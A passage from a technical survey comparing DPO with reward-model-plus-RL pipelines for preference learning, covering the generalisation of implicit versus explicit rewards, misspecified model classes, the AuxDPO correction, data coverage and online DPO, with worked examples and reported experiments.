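| RewardMATH | Same domain, different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Different domain | 0.505 | 0.517 |

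On ordinary chat data, the explicit reward is about 11 percentage points more accurate than the implicit reward. The implicit reward also does badly when the wording changes, and after training on maths, its accuracy falls almost to chance on another set of maths problems. But when reward models are trained on chat and tested on maths and code, the implicit reward is about 10 points more accurate, a reversal that prediction 2 does not explain.

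These results are consistent with an explicit reward model learning more from each comparison, at least for text like its training data. They do not show how many more comparisons the implicit reward would need to match the explicit model's accuracy. Finding out would require measuring accuracy at several dataset sizes. If the implicit reward's accuracy levels off as data grow, it might never reach that level, and the difference would then come from bias rather than sample size.

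### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues attribute the pipeline's advantage to a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that in many problems recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a model that finds routes needs to learn which way to turn at every point. Comparisons between a few routes may be enough for learning to judge routes but far from enough for learning to find them.

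If the reward is simple, the pipeline's first stage has to learn only that reward. The second stage then searches for a policy that is optimal for it, which rules out most policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that, when the second stage can find that optimal policy exactly, the result is the same as fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood, restricted to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO instead searches all the policies the network can represent.

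Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when the two classes match, there are as many possible reward functions as policies, so the standard argument from class size gives neither method an advantage. They rely instead on the tendency of large networks to learn simple functions from few examples. The explicit reward model could then learn a simple function that fits the comparisons, while DPO, which fits the same data through word probabilities, reaches a different solution. The equivalence theorem allows this because it guarantees only that both methods have the same set of optima.

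To support the claim that judging summaries is simple, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the explicit reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well at best-of-N as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. These results would be expected if a small network can already represent the reward, but also if noisy labels or too few comparisons limited accuracy, since a larger network fixes neither problem. The experiment also does not measure how hard it is to *write* a good summary, which is the other half of the claim.

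Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They proved that a network does not have to be able to generate correct responses for its implicit reward to judge them accurately, so having to do both does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, not on how high it is, so a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while almost never producing a correct answer. For a reward gap of $\delta$ between correct and wrong answers, the probability of a correct answer need not rise by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy is right once in a billion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward ranks answers perfectly may still be right only once in 45,000.

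Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every network. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B to prefer orderings of the points that form such a cycle. On new networks, the explicit reward ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. Yet the model behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

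This refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate in order to judge with an implicit reward. It leaves open whether learning to judge takes more comparisons when the reward is computed from word probabilities. The proof shows that a suitable policy exists but not how much data is needed to find it through training, and both rewards were nearly perfect in the experiment, so a difference in data requirements would be hard to see. It also doesn't refute the broader hypothesis about trained policies. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why policies from the pipeline outperform those from DPO.

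### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. The mechanism is easiest to see when every response is a single token and training changes only the last layer of the network, which has a separate set of weights for each token. Suppose the comparisons rank "yes" above "no". DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of those two tokens, so training changes only their weights. The weights for "sure" and "never" stay the same, so the implicit reward cannot rank them, however well the rest of the network represents their meanings.

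An explicit reward model scores every response by applying the same weights to the network's internal representation of the text. If the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes", training that raises the score of "yes" also raises the score of "sure". Razin and colleagues proved, under the two simplifications, that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that were not in the training data, while the explicit reward can generalise to them if the representations are good enough.

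With longer responses, an implicit reward can do worse than chance, because making one word more likely tends to make its synonyms less likely in the same place in a sentence. In a small experiment with four models, the researchers trained explicit and implicit rewards to score four ways of agreeing with a statement above four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked the training responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still always ranked agreement higher, but the implicit reward had learned particular phrases and did so only 2% of the time.

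This account explains the results on changed wording well and plausibly explains the weaker performance on ordinary chat data, because new responses usually express familiar ideas in new words. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes. An implicit reward uses the network's representation at every point in the response, not just at the end, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Neither difference explained the gap, which is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' finding that removing the reference policy helped but the implicit reward still performed worse.

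Sensitivity to wording does not explain why the implicit reward was better at judging maths and code after training on chat. At most, it implies that the explicit reward should have no advantage there. Razin and colleagues conclude that other factors must be involved and leave them to future work. The same result is hard to reconcile with the generation–verification account, under which the explicit reward is simpler and better learned and so should not lose by 10 points. That account also doesn't explain why paraphrasing does so much damage. Shi and colleagues' sparsity result has little to do with changes in wording or domain, because it concerns how quickly estimates improve on data of a fixed kind.

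The explanations partly overlap. The dense target in the example with four first words and the sensitivity to synonyms both arise because a policy has to represent the quality of a whole response as a series of choices between words. How many more comparisons DPO needs in practice because of this, if any, probably depends on how varied their wording is. A dataset with many phrasings of the same thing should help an implicit reward more than an explicit one, which already generalizes across similar responses. None of the experiments above tested this.

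### Accurate rankings and good policies

Most of this evidence measures how well a reward ranks pairs rather than the quality of the policy. Ranking accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but the policy also depends on the size of the gap. For the same two responses as before, with a true gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, a reward model that puts the gap at 5 ranks them correctly. However, the resulting policy gives the better response 99% of the time instead of 73%, and its regret is 0.28, more than twice that of the untrained reference policy.

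Best-of-N also ignores the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by five does not change which response scores highest. Unsurprisingly, then, accuracy and best-of-N agreed in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, but their agreement is weaker evidence about policies trained with a KL penalty. For DPO, Rafailov and Chittepu's team had already found no clear link between accuracy and policy quality.

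The size of the gaps between rewards can also affect training. Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards separated responses more widely than implicit ones, even after adjusting for scale. Earlier theoretical work showed that reinforcement learning is slow when a policy's responses all receive similar rewards. An explicit reward could therefore lead to a better policy for reasons unrelated to its accuracy or the number of comparisons.

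The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that a model can rank answers well and still rarely write a correct one, but it is not evidence that the two-stage pipeline would have written better answers. An explicit reward with the same gap between correct and wrong answers has the same best policy at the same $\beta$, which is also almost never right if the reference policy almost never is. Weakening the penalty would change the best policy, but PPO would still need to sample a correct cycle before it could learn to produce one, and more human comparisons of finished routes would do little to help it find the first.

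## What each method converges to when its model is wrong

With unlimited comparisons, sampling error disappears, so any remaining difference between the two methods comes from what their models cannot represent. According to prediction 4, the better method then depends on which model is too limited, and DPO's result also depends on which pairs people compared. To isolate these effects, assume exact optimisation and people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward class is *right* if it contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy class is right if it contains the policy with the highest value, where value is again average reward minus the KL penalty.

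### Four cases

Shi and colleagues prove a result for each combination:

| Reward class | Policy class | Ranking | Can the difference be strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Equal, and both optimal | No |
| Right | Wrong | Pipeline at least as good | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | DPO at least as good | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either | Yes, in both directions |

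The proofs of strictness use variations on one small problem. A prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and people compare every pair equally often. The restricted policies have probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. They can favour the first response over the second, or the reverse, but cannot raise both equally. Their implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and $0$ up to a constant, so the third response's reward is always halfway between the other two. A restricted reward model has the same defect.

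With $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy has a value of 0.67 and the best unrestricted policy a value of 0.96. The constructions then give these values:

| What is wrong | Pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward class only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, policy class larger, first version | 0.67 | approaches 0.96 |
| Both, policy class larger, second version | 0.73 | 0.67 |
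| Both, reward class larger, first version | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Both, reward class larger, second version | 0.89 | 0.89, higher by about 0.000005 |

If only the policy class is wrong, the pipeline learns the true reward and then chooses the best policy available. DPO chooses from the same policies, so it can tie at best. In the example, the pipeline gives almost all the probability to one of the two good responses, while DPO stays at the reference policy for every $\beta$. This is because the even split between the first two responses pulls $\theta$ towards zero, and the effects of the comparisons with the third response cancel out. When $\beta$ is above one third, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy outweighs the gain in reward, so the pipeline stays there too and the two methods tie.

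In the third case, the reward model is restricted instead of the policy class. The reward model fits the comparisons best by giving all three responses the same score, so the second stage has nothing to improve and returns the reference policy. DPO's policy class contains the optimal policy, which predicts every choice probability correctly and therefore minimises the loss.

When the reward and policy classes are both wrong and do not match, which method does better can depend on luck. In the second version with a larger policy class, the reward model can represent only one function, which scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This function wrongly ranks the first response above the second, and it fits the comparisons worse than DPO's constant implicit reward. But favouring the first response happens to reduce the third response's probability from 33% to 24%, so the two-stage pipeline produces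 the better policy.

That example complicates a principle that Shi and colleagues draw from their analysis, that better reward learning gives a better policy. The principle cannot be true if "better reward learning" means a higher likelihood on the comparisons. The policy's quality depends on whether the reward's errors push the policy towards bad responses, and a developer cannot tell that from the training loss.

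The inequality in the last row is strict, but the loss is only about five millionths. The pipeline's reward model overstates the gap between good and bad responses, and its policy becomes slightly too concentrated. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a more expressive reward model can overfit when the policy is constrained. The example rules out a universal ranking, but it doesn't show that the problem is ever large.

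They also bound the regret caused by a wrong class. DPO's regret is at most the largest error in its implicit reward gaps. The pipeline's regret is at most the largest error in the reward model's gaps, plus the largest difference between those gaps and the final policy's implicit gaps. The second term is zero when the policy can follow the reward model exactly. These bounds can be loose. In the second case, DPO's largest gap error is 1, but its regret is 0.29.

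### Rewards that are nearly right

Nika and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about wrong reward classes in a different way. They assume that no weighted sum of the reward model's features equals the true reward, but one comes within $\varepsilon$ of it for every response. Their bound on the pipeline's loss then includes an extra $2\varepsilon$ that more data cannot remove. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the extra loss could be as much as 0.1.

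For DPO, the extra term is the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a multiple of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*$ is the unrestricted optimum. Nika and colleagues suggest reducing $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows, which makes the second quantity go to zero if the KL divergence stays bounded.

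That condition is demanding, because $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is exactly the regret of the log-linear policy, by the regret identity used earlier. It goes to zero only if log-linear policies can approach the optimum as the penalty weakens. The restricted policies in the three-response problem cannot do this when the third response is the best. For example, if the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the best available policy is uniform and gives the third response only a third of the time. As $\beta$ falls, the regret approaches two thirds and the KL grows without limit.

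The result is therefore consistent with the third case when the policy class is adequate, but it offers DPO no protection when the class is inadequate. It also concerns only upper bounds, so a larger bound for the pipeline does not prove that the pipeline does worse.

### DPO as a weighted projection

The four cases show how the methods rank, but not which policy DPO converges to when its policy class is misspecified. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) characterises that policy with a short proof.

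Take one pair of responses that people compared $n$ times. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that a person prefers the first response, and $p_r$ the probability that a reward function $r$ predicts. With unlimited data, DPO's loss on this pair is $n$ times

$$-p^*\log p_r - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_r) = d(p^*\,\|\,p_r) + H(p^*).$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes, and $H$, the entropy of the human choice, does not depend on the policy. Adding up all the pairs, DPO therefore finds

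$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\,\in\,\mathcal{R}_\Pi}\;\sum_{i} n_i\, d\big(p^*_i\,\|\,p_{r,i}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the compared pairs, including their prompts, and $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policies in $\Pi$ can express. DPO thus projects the true reward onto this set, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. The result is a pseudo-true value, so the counts can affect it when the set does not contain the true reward.

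The pipeline's first stage is the same kind of projection, so a reward model with the same restriction would be just as sensitive to the counts. The pipeline avoids this sensitivity only when its reward model can represent more than its policy can.

### Accurate comparisons that make the policy worse

Gopalan and colleagues show how much the counts can matter. They use the same restricted policies and uniform reference policy, but their rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is now the best. Write $u = \beta\theta$. The policy's implicit gaps are then:

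| Pair | True gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| First minus second | −1 | $2u$ |
| First minus third | 1 | $u$ |
| Second minus third | 2 | $-u$ |

No value of $u$ matches all three, because the first and third rows require a negative $u$, which favours the second response, while the middle row requires a positive one.

A squared loss makes the compromise easy to calculate. It approximates DPO's logistic loss when the gaps are small, since $d$ is then about one eighth of the squared difference between the true and predicted gaps. If $n_{12}$, $n_{13}$ and $n_{23}$ are the numbers of comparisons, the loss is proportional to

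$$n_{12}(2u+1)^2 + n_{13}(u-1)^2 + n_{23}(u+2)^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$u = \beta\theta = \frac{n_{13} - 2n_{12} - 2n_{23}}{n_{13} + 4n_{12} + n_{23}}.$$

With equal counts, $u = -3/6 = -0.5$, which is also the pipeline's solution under a strong penalty. Near the reference policy, the average reward is about $1 - \theta/3$ and the KL is about $\theta^2/3$, so the second stage maximises $1 - \theta/3 - \beta\theta^2/3$, which peaks at $\beta\theta = -0.5$. The two solutions agree because, whenever pairs come from the reference policy and the loss is squared, DPO weights errors in the same way as the value gradient does at the reference policy.

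Now suppose people compare the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. The formula gives $u = 30/75 = +0.4$, so the policy moves in the wrong direction. Gopalan and colleagues calculated both cases with the logistic loss:

| Comparisons (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3) | $\beta\theta$ with squared loss | $\theta$ reported for DPO | Reported policy | Reported average reward |
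|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.50 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.895 |

The reported values are consistent with $\beta = 1$, and solving the logistic equations directly gives the same values of $\theta$. The squared and logistic losses give slightly different results for equal counts because the logistic loss gives less weight to the large gap between the second and third responses. With the unbalanced counts, the average reward falls from 1.0 under the reference policy to about 0.9, and the best response becomes the least likely.

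This happens even without labeling errors. People prefer the first response to the third 73% of the time, but the policy can fit this preference only by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response. With the squared loss, DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction whenever more than two thirds of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. With the logistic loss, the threshold is about 65% if the other two pairs are equally common.

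Weakening the penalty makes the choice of pairs more important. DPO's estimate of $u$ does not depend on $\beta$ in this example, so $\theta = u/\beta$ grows as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy learned from the unbalanced data gives the second-best response 98% of the time and the best one 0.03% of the time. The policy learned from the balanced data gives the best response about 99% of the time.

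Unlike DPO, the pipeline is guaranteed not to lower the average reward in this way if it has learned the true reward. It can always choose the reference policy, which has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy it chooses instead must have at least as high an average reward.

Gopalan and colleagues stress that the failure occurs despite ideal coverage, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. But this coverage is of single responses, and the failure comes from how the pairs are chosen. If developers drew both responses in each pair independently from this reference policy, the three kinds of comparison would be about equally common, and DPO would move in the right direction. The example shows a risk for datasets built in other ways, such as by choosing pairs for their contrast or taking responses from several models.

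### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, based on the fact that a restricted policy cannot respond to every change in the reward. Near the reference policy, adding an amount $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward leaves the pipeline's solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

In the three-response example, this condition requires only that $\delta$ be the same for the first two responses. Raising both rewards by the same amount gives the policy no reason to change $\theta$ in either direction. The true reward then splits into a part that the policy can use and a part that it cannot:

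$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The first part is the implicit reward of the pipeline's solution under a strong penalty.

AuxDPO adds $\delta$ to the implicit reward inside DPO's loss and fits it jointly with the policy, subject to this condition. The combined reward can match all the choice probabilities exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues report $\theta = -0.50$ and an average reward of 1.20 for both the balanced and the unbalanced comparisons. Two other variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, moved the wrong way on the unbalanced data. DPOP adds a penalty for making preferred responses less likely.

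The theorem behind AuxDPO requires a strong penalty, and $\beta = 1$ is too weak for it to be accurate here. The pipeline's exact solution at $\beta = 1$ is about $\theta = -1.0$, with an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO corrects the direction but moves $\theta$ only half as far. At $\beta = 10$ the approximation is much better, since the exact solution has $\beta\theta \approx -0.53$.

The version for language models departs further from the theory. It gives each response in the dataset its own adjustable offset, so each comparison has two. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, only offsets of zero would satisfy the exact condition on the dataset, and AuxDPO would reduce to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace this condition with a penalty calculated on each batch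 and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Any improvement could then come from the offsets loosening the fit to individual comparisons, an effect the theorem does not cover.

AuxDPO did improve results in their experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, either on UltraFeedback's chat comparisons or on comparisons made from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. For the second, they held out a fifth of the data for testing. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions the model answered correctly after training.

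| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

They also measured how often a model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On this measure, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. But AuxDPO needed more memory than DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

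In a further experiment that bears more directly on misspecification, they trained only part of each network, ranging from three quarters of its layers to just the last layer or a small adapter within it. They describe AuxDPO's advantage as significant in the most restricted settings. A wrong policy class could produce this pattern, because the best policy in a more restricted class is usually further from the optimal policy. But none of the experiments includes a reward-model pipeline, so they cannot show whether AuxDPO brings the policy closer to the pipeline's solution. The researchers also did not vary the mix of pairs in their language-model experiments, although AuxDPO is meant to fix sensitivity to that mix.

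### Weakening each class in GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2-large. They treated an existing harmlessness reward model, also built on GPT-2-large, as the true reward so they could measure every policy against it. They fine-tuned the language model on 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained policies on 10,000 prompts and evaluated them on 2,000 others. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

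They made each class strong or weak as follows:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The true reward model itself | A model trained on human comparisons, with only its last block and scoring layer adjustable |
| Policy | All layers trained | First half of the blocks frozen |

The pipeline did better when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were weak to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The ranking therefore reversed, consistent with prediction 4.

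The comparison is less direct than it appears because the DPO policies were trained with online DPO, using fresh pairs labelled with each response's exact probability of winning under the true reward. This matters most when the reward model is weak, because the pipeline then relied on a model fitted to a limited set of comparisons, while DPO had access to the true reward throughout training. With this much better information, DPO would probably have won even if the pipeline's reward class had been right. A fairer test would give both methods the same comparisons, restrict only the reward model's class, and add data until the results stopped changing.

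The experiment with a weak policy is better matched, since both methods used the true reward and the policy's own responses. The pipeline's second stage minimised the squared difference between true and implicit reward gaps instead of using PPO, while DPO used the logistic loss on the same kind of pairs. The result is therefore evidence about the difference between maximising value and maximising likelihood, and it is consistent with a theorem in the same paper that fresh samples cannot always fix DPO when the policy class is wrong. The experiment does not test ordinary DPO or its sensitivity to the pairs in a fixed dataset.

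Even here, freezing layers may not fully explain the pipeline's lead. In the experiments with both classes strong, Shi and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and the pipeline gained a clear advantage as the scale increased. They attribute this to the difference between the two losses, which matters more when reward gaps are large. The pipeline can therefore lead without any misspecification, so the relevant measure is how much its lead grows when half the policy is frozen and the reward scale stays the same.

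The experiment with both classes weak cannot confirm or refute much, since the theory allows either method to win there.

These artificial restrictions only partly resemble practice. Developers sometimes train small parts of large models to save memory, and InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. But no developer has a perfect reward model, and a small model trained in full may have different limitations from a larger one with most of its layers frozen. Half of GPT-2-large still has hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters. The optimal policy is only assumed to lie outside that class, and a policy could also fall short because training was brief or difficult.

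### Disagreement between the methods as a test

If the reward model is flexible and the policy class is in doubt, a Hausman test could check the policy class by comparing DPO's implicit rewards, the efficient estimates, with the explicit rewards, the robust ones. Shi and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues both analyse why the two methods disagree, but neither group uses the disagreement to test the policy class.

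The test would work well in the three-response example. Under the restricted policies, the sum of the first two implicit rewards minus twice the third must be zero. For the true rewards, this quantity is $1 + 2 - 0 = 3$. A reward model with a free score for each response would estimate it from the 60 unbalanced comparisons with a standard error of roughly 1. The estimate would therefore be about three standard errors from zero, which would reveal the misspecification in the same data that lead DPO in the wrong direction.

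A disagreement would be much harder to interpret with language models. Standard errors are difficult to calculate when a network has more parameters than there are comparisons, and training can stop at different solutions that fit equally well. Razin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit rewards also generalise differently to new wording, so they could disagree on new responses even if both classes were right. Agreement would not show that the classes are right either, since matching classes lead to the same policy however wrong they are.

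The projection result suggests a simpler check that needs only DPO. A developer could train the policy twice on the same comparisons, giving some kinds of pairs more weight the second time. With enough data and a correct policy class, both runs should reach the same policy. If they differed by more than runs with new random seeds and resampled comparisons do, the policy class would be suspect. The same experiment would also test the second half of prediction 4 on a language model. Gopalan and colleagues support it with a proof and an example with three responses.

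## What on-policy sampling adds when the reward model has no extra data

DPO's result can depend on which pairs people compared, and online DPO adds pairs sampled from the current policy. When a reward model fitted to the original comparisons labels these pairs, the training uses no new human preferences, yet the resulting policies often beat ordinary DPO. This fits poorly with prediction 1, under which the two methods should do about equally well when their classes match. It also raises the question, for prediction 5, of where the improvement comes from if the new labels contain no new information about what people want.

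### Labels without new judgments

The information argument is short. Let $D$ be the human comparisons. The reward model depends only on $D$, the starting network and random numbers, and so does the policy that writes the new responses. The new labels depend only on the reward model and those responses. For anyone who already has $D$ and the starting network, the labels therefore contain nothing further about the true reward:

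$$I(r^*;\ \text{new labels} \mid D,\ \text{starting network}) = 0.$$

In the earlier example, 100 comparisons of A and B gave a 95% interval for the reward gap of about 0.55 to 1.44. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 new labels from the fitted reward model, which picks B 73% of the time. The interval from the new labels alone would be about 0.95 to 1.04. It measures how well the policy has copied the reward model, while the uncertainty about people's preferences is as large as before. Murphy and Topel's warning about treating a first-step estimate as exact applies here.

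Swamy and colleagues add that sampling is unnecessary in principle, because dynamic programming could use the reward model to find the best policy without drawing any responses. Nobody can do that calculation for real text, so developers sample. Any benefit from sampling must then come from how training uses the information it already has.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is how well the compared responses represent those the trained policy will produce. One simple measure is the probability that the trained policy gives a response, divided by the probability that the source of the dataset gave it. If the policy gives a response 50% of the time and the source gave it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50.

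Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that DPO and IPO need better data coverage than methods that sample from the current policy. The reason is the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The pipeline's second stage samples those responses, so it can estimate and enforce the penalty. DPO calculates log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so no term in its loss directly limits how probable other responses become.

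Bounded scores give the pipeline some further protection. The policy it selects must do at least as well as the reference policy on the second-stage objective, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\max \hat r - \min \hat r}{\beta}.$$

In the earlier case, nobody compared C with A or B, so DPO's loss did not limit C's probability. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores C 1 higher than the other two. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the pipeline produces C 58% of the time, which is bad but limited. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces C 99.99% of the time, so it offers little protection when the penalty is weak.

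One remedy for DPO's poor control of the KL is to sample from the policy during training, estimate the KL from those samples and add it to the loss. This needs no labels. According to Swamy and colleagues, it does not completely close the gap to online methods, so poor control of the KL probably does not fully explain that gap.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* develops a theory of how coverage changes during training. It measures coverage as the variance of response features under the best policy divided by their variance under the policy that supplied the pairs, so a higher number means worse coverage. Suppose the reference policy supplied the pairs, and the only feature is present in 1% of its responses and in half of the best policy's. The variances are 0.0099 and 0.25, so coverage is about 25.

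The paper studies log-linear policies whose class contains the best policy. One learner draws all its pairs from the reference policy. The other draws a new batch from each updated policy and runs DPO on it. To estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, they need roughly

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\;\;\text{offline}, \qquad \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)\;\;\text{on-policy},$$

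leaving out constants and smaller terms, where $C$ is the worst coverage within the allowed region and $R$ is that region's radius. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. The first batch has to be large enough to overcome poor coverage, but each update leads to a policy whose responses are more informative.

However, the judge in this theorem is an exact oracle that labels every new pair according to people's true preferences, so its labels amount to new human judgments. According to the paper, with any other judge the policy would converge to that judge's preferences instead. If the judge is a reward model fitted to old comparisons, the theorem describes how fast the policy approaches that model's optimum, which may be a poor policy.

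A second algorithm in the same paper also converges fast without purely on-policy data. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to keep the worst prediction error small. It needs only two rounds, and its guarantee does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. The paper also notes that in the linear setting, a learner given exact reward differences instead of win-or-lose labels can recover the best policy from a fixed sample, without repeated sampling.

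### When fresh pairs correct the objective

Fresh pairs can also change what DPO optimises. As the gradients given earlier show, DPO uses errors in probabilities instead of errors in reward gaps. For small errors, that means multiplying each gap error by the slope $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling scheme called PILAF that cancels this slope. It draws pairs in proportion to

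$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi(y')}{\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)} = \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,\big(2 + e^{\Delta\hat r} + e^{-\Delta\hat r}\big).$$

The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary on-policy sampling. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from a policy moved further from the reference policy and the other from a policy moved closer to it. Relative to on-policy sampling, a pair with an implicit gap of 4 appears 14 times as often as a pair with no gap, which compensates for the likelihood's weak response to the pair with the larger gap.

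With these pairs, the gradient of online DPO approximates the gradient of the true value only while the remaining errors are small. If the implicit gap is 0 and the true gap is 1, the error in probability is 0.23 and the approximation gives 0.25. If the true gap is 4, the error is 0.48 but the approximation gives 1. This explains why, in the GPT-2-large result, the pipeline began to outperform online DPO as the reward scale increased.

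How much the fresh pairs help depends on which class, if any, is wrong. If both classes are right, ordinary DPO already has the correct optimum, so better sampling can only speed up learning. If only the policy class is wrong, Shi and colleagues prove that for some problems online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with PILAF. The problem with three responses and rewards of 1, 1 and 0 shows how this could happen. The gradients from the comparisons cancel at the reference policy, so exact training never moves $\theta$ away from it.

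That tie is unstable, though. With $\beta = 0.1$, a small push towards either good response makes the policy sample that response more often, which strengthens the push. Online DPO then moves to a policy about as good as the pipeline's, whereas ordinary DPO would return to the reference policy. In this problem, the noise in real training would probably break the tie.

If both classes are wrong and match, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and the pipeline. In their analysis the fresh labels come from true preferences. What happens when they do not is easiest to see in Gopalan and colleagues' problem, where unbalanced comparisons led ordinary DPO in the wrong direction. Adding fresh pairs from the current policy gives these results:

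| Judge of the fresh pairs | $\theta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reward model with the policy's restriction, fitted to the old comparisons | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reward model with a free score per response, fitted to the old comparisons | −0.87 | 1.36 |
| People | −0.87 | 1.36 |

The calculation assumes $\beta = 1$, unlimited comparisons in the same unbalanced proportions as before, and labels drawn according to the judge's probabilities. The reference policy's average reward is 1.

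A restricted reward model makes the same mistake as the policy and repeats it in every label. A reward model with free scores learns the true gaps from the same unbalanced comparisons, so its labels are as useful as new human ones. Prediction 5 is therefore compatible with a large online advantage, as long as the reward model can represent something the policy cannot.

### The summarisation experiments

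Swamy and colleagues directly tested prediction 1 on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on human-written summaries. They then trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from the same checkpoint, each with one pass through about 93,000 human comparisons.

For online DPO, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and kept the best and worst as a training pair. They used the same loss, optimiser and settings as for ordinary DPO. They sampled once, before training, so the responses were strictly on-policy only at the start. They then used GPT-4o to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The table gives each policy's win rate in per cent, from experiments with three seeds.

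| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the supervised model beats ordinary DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of updates. For the smaller model, an online round after DPO adds 9.6 points, while a second pass through the human comparisons adds 2.5. For the larger model, starting from the DPO policy is no better than starting from the supervised one.

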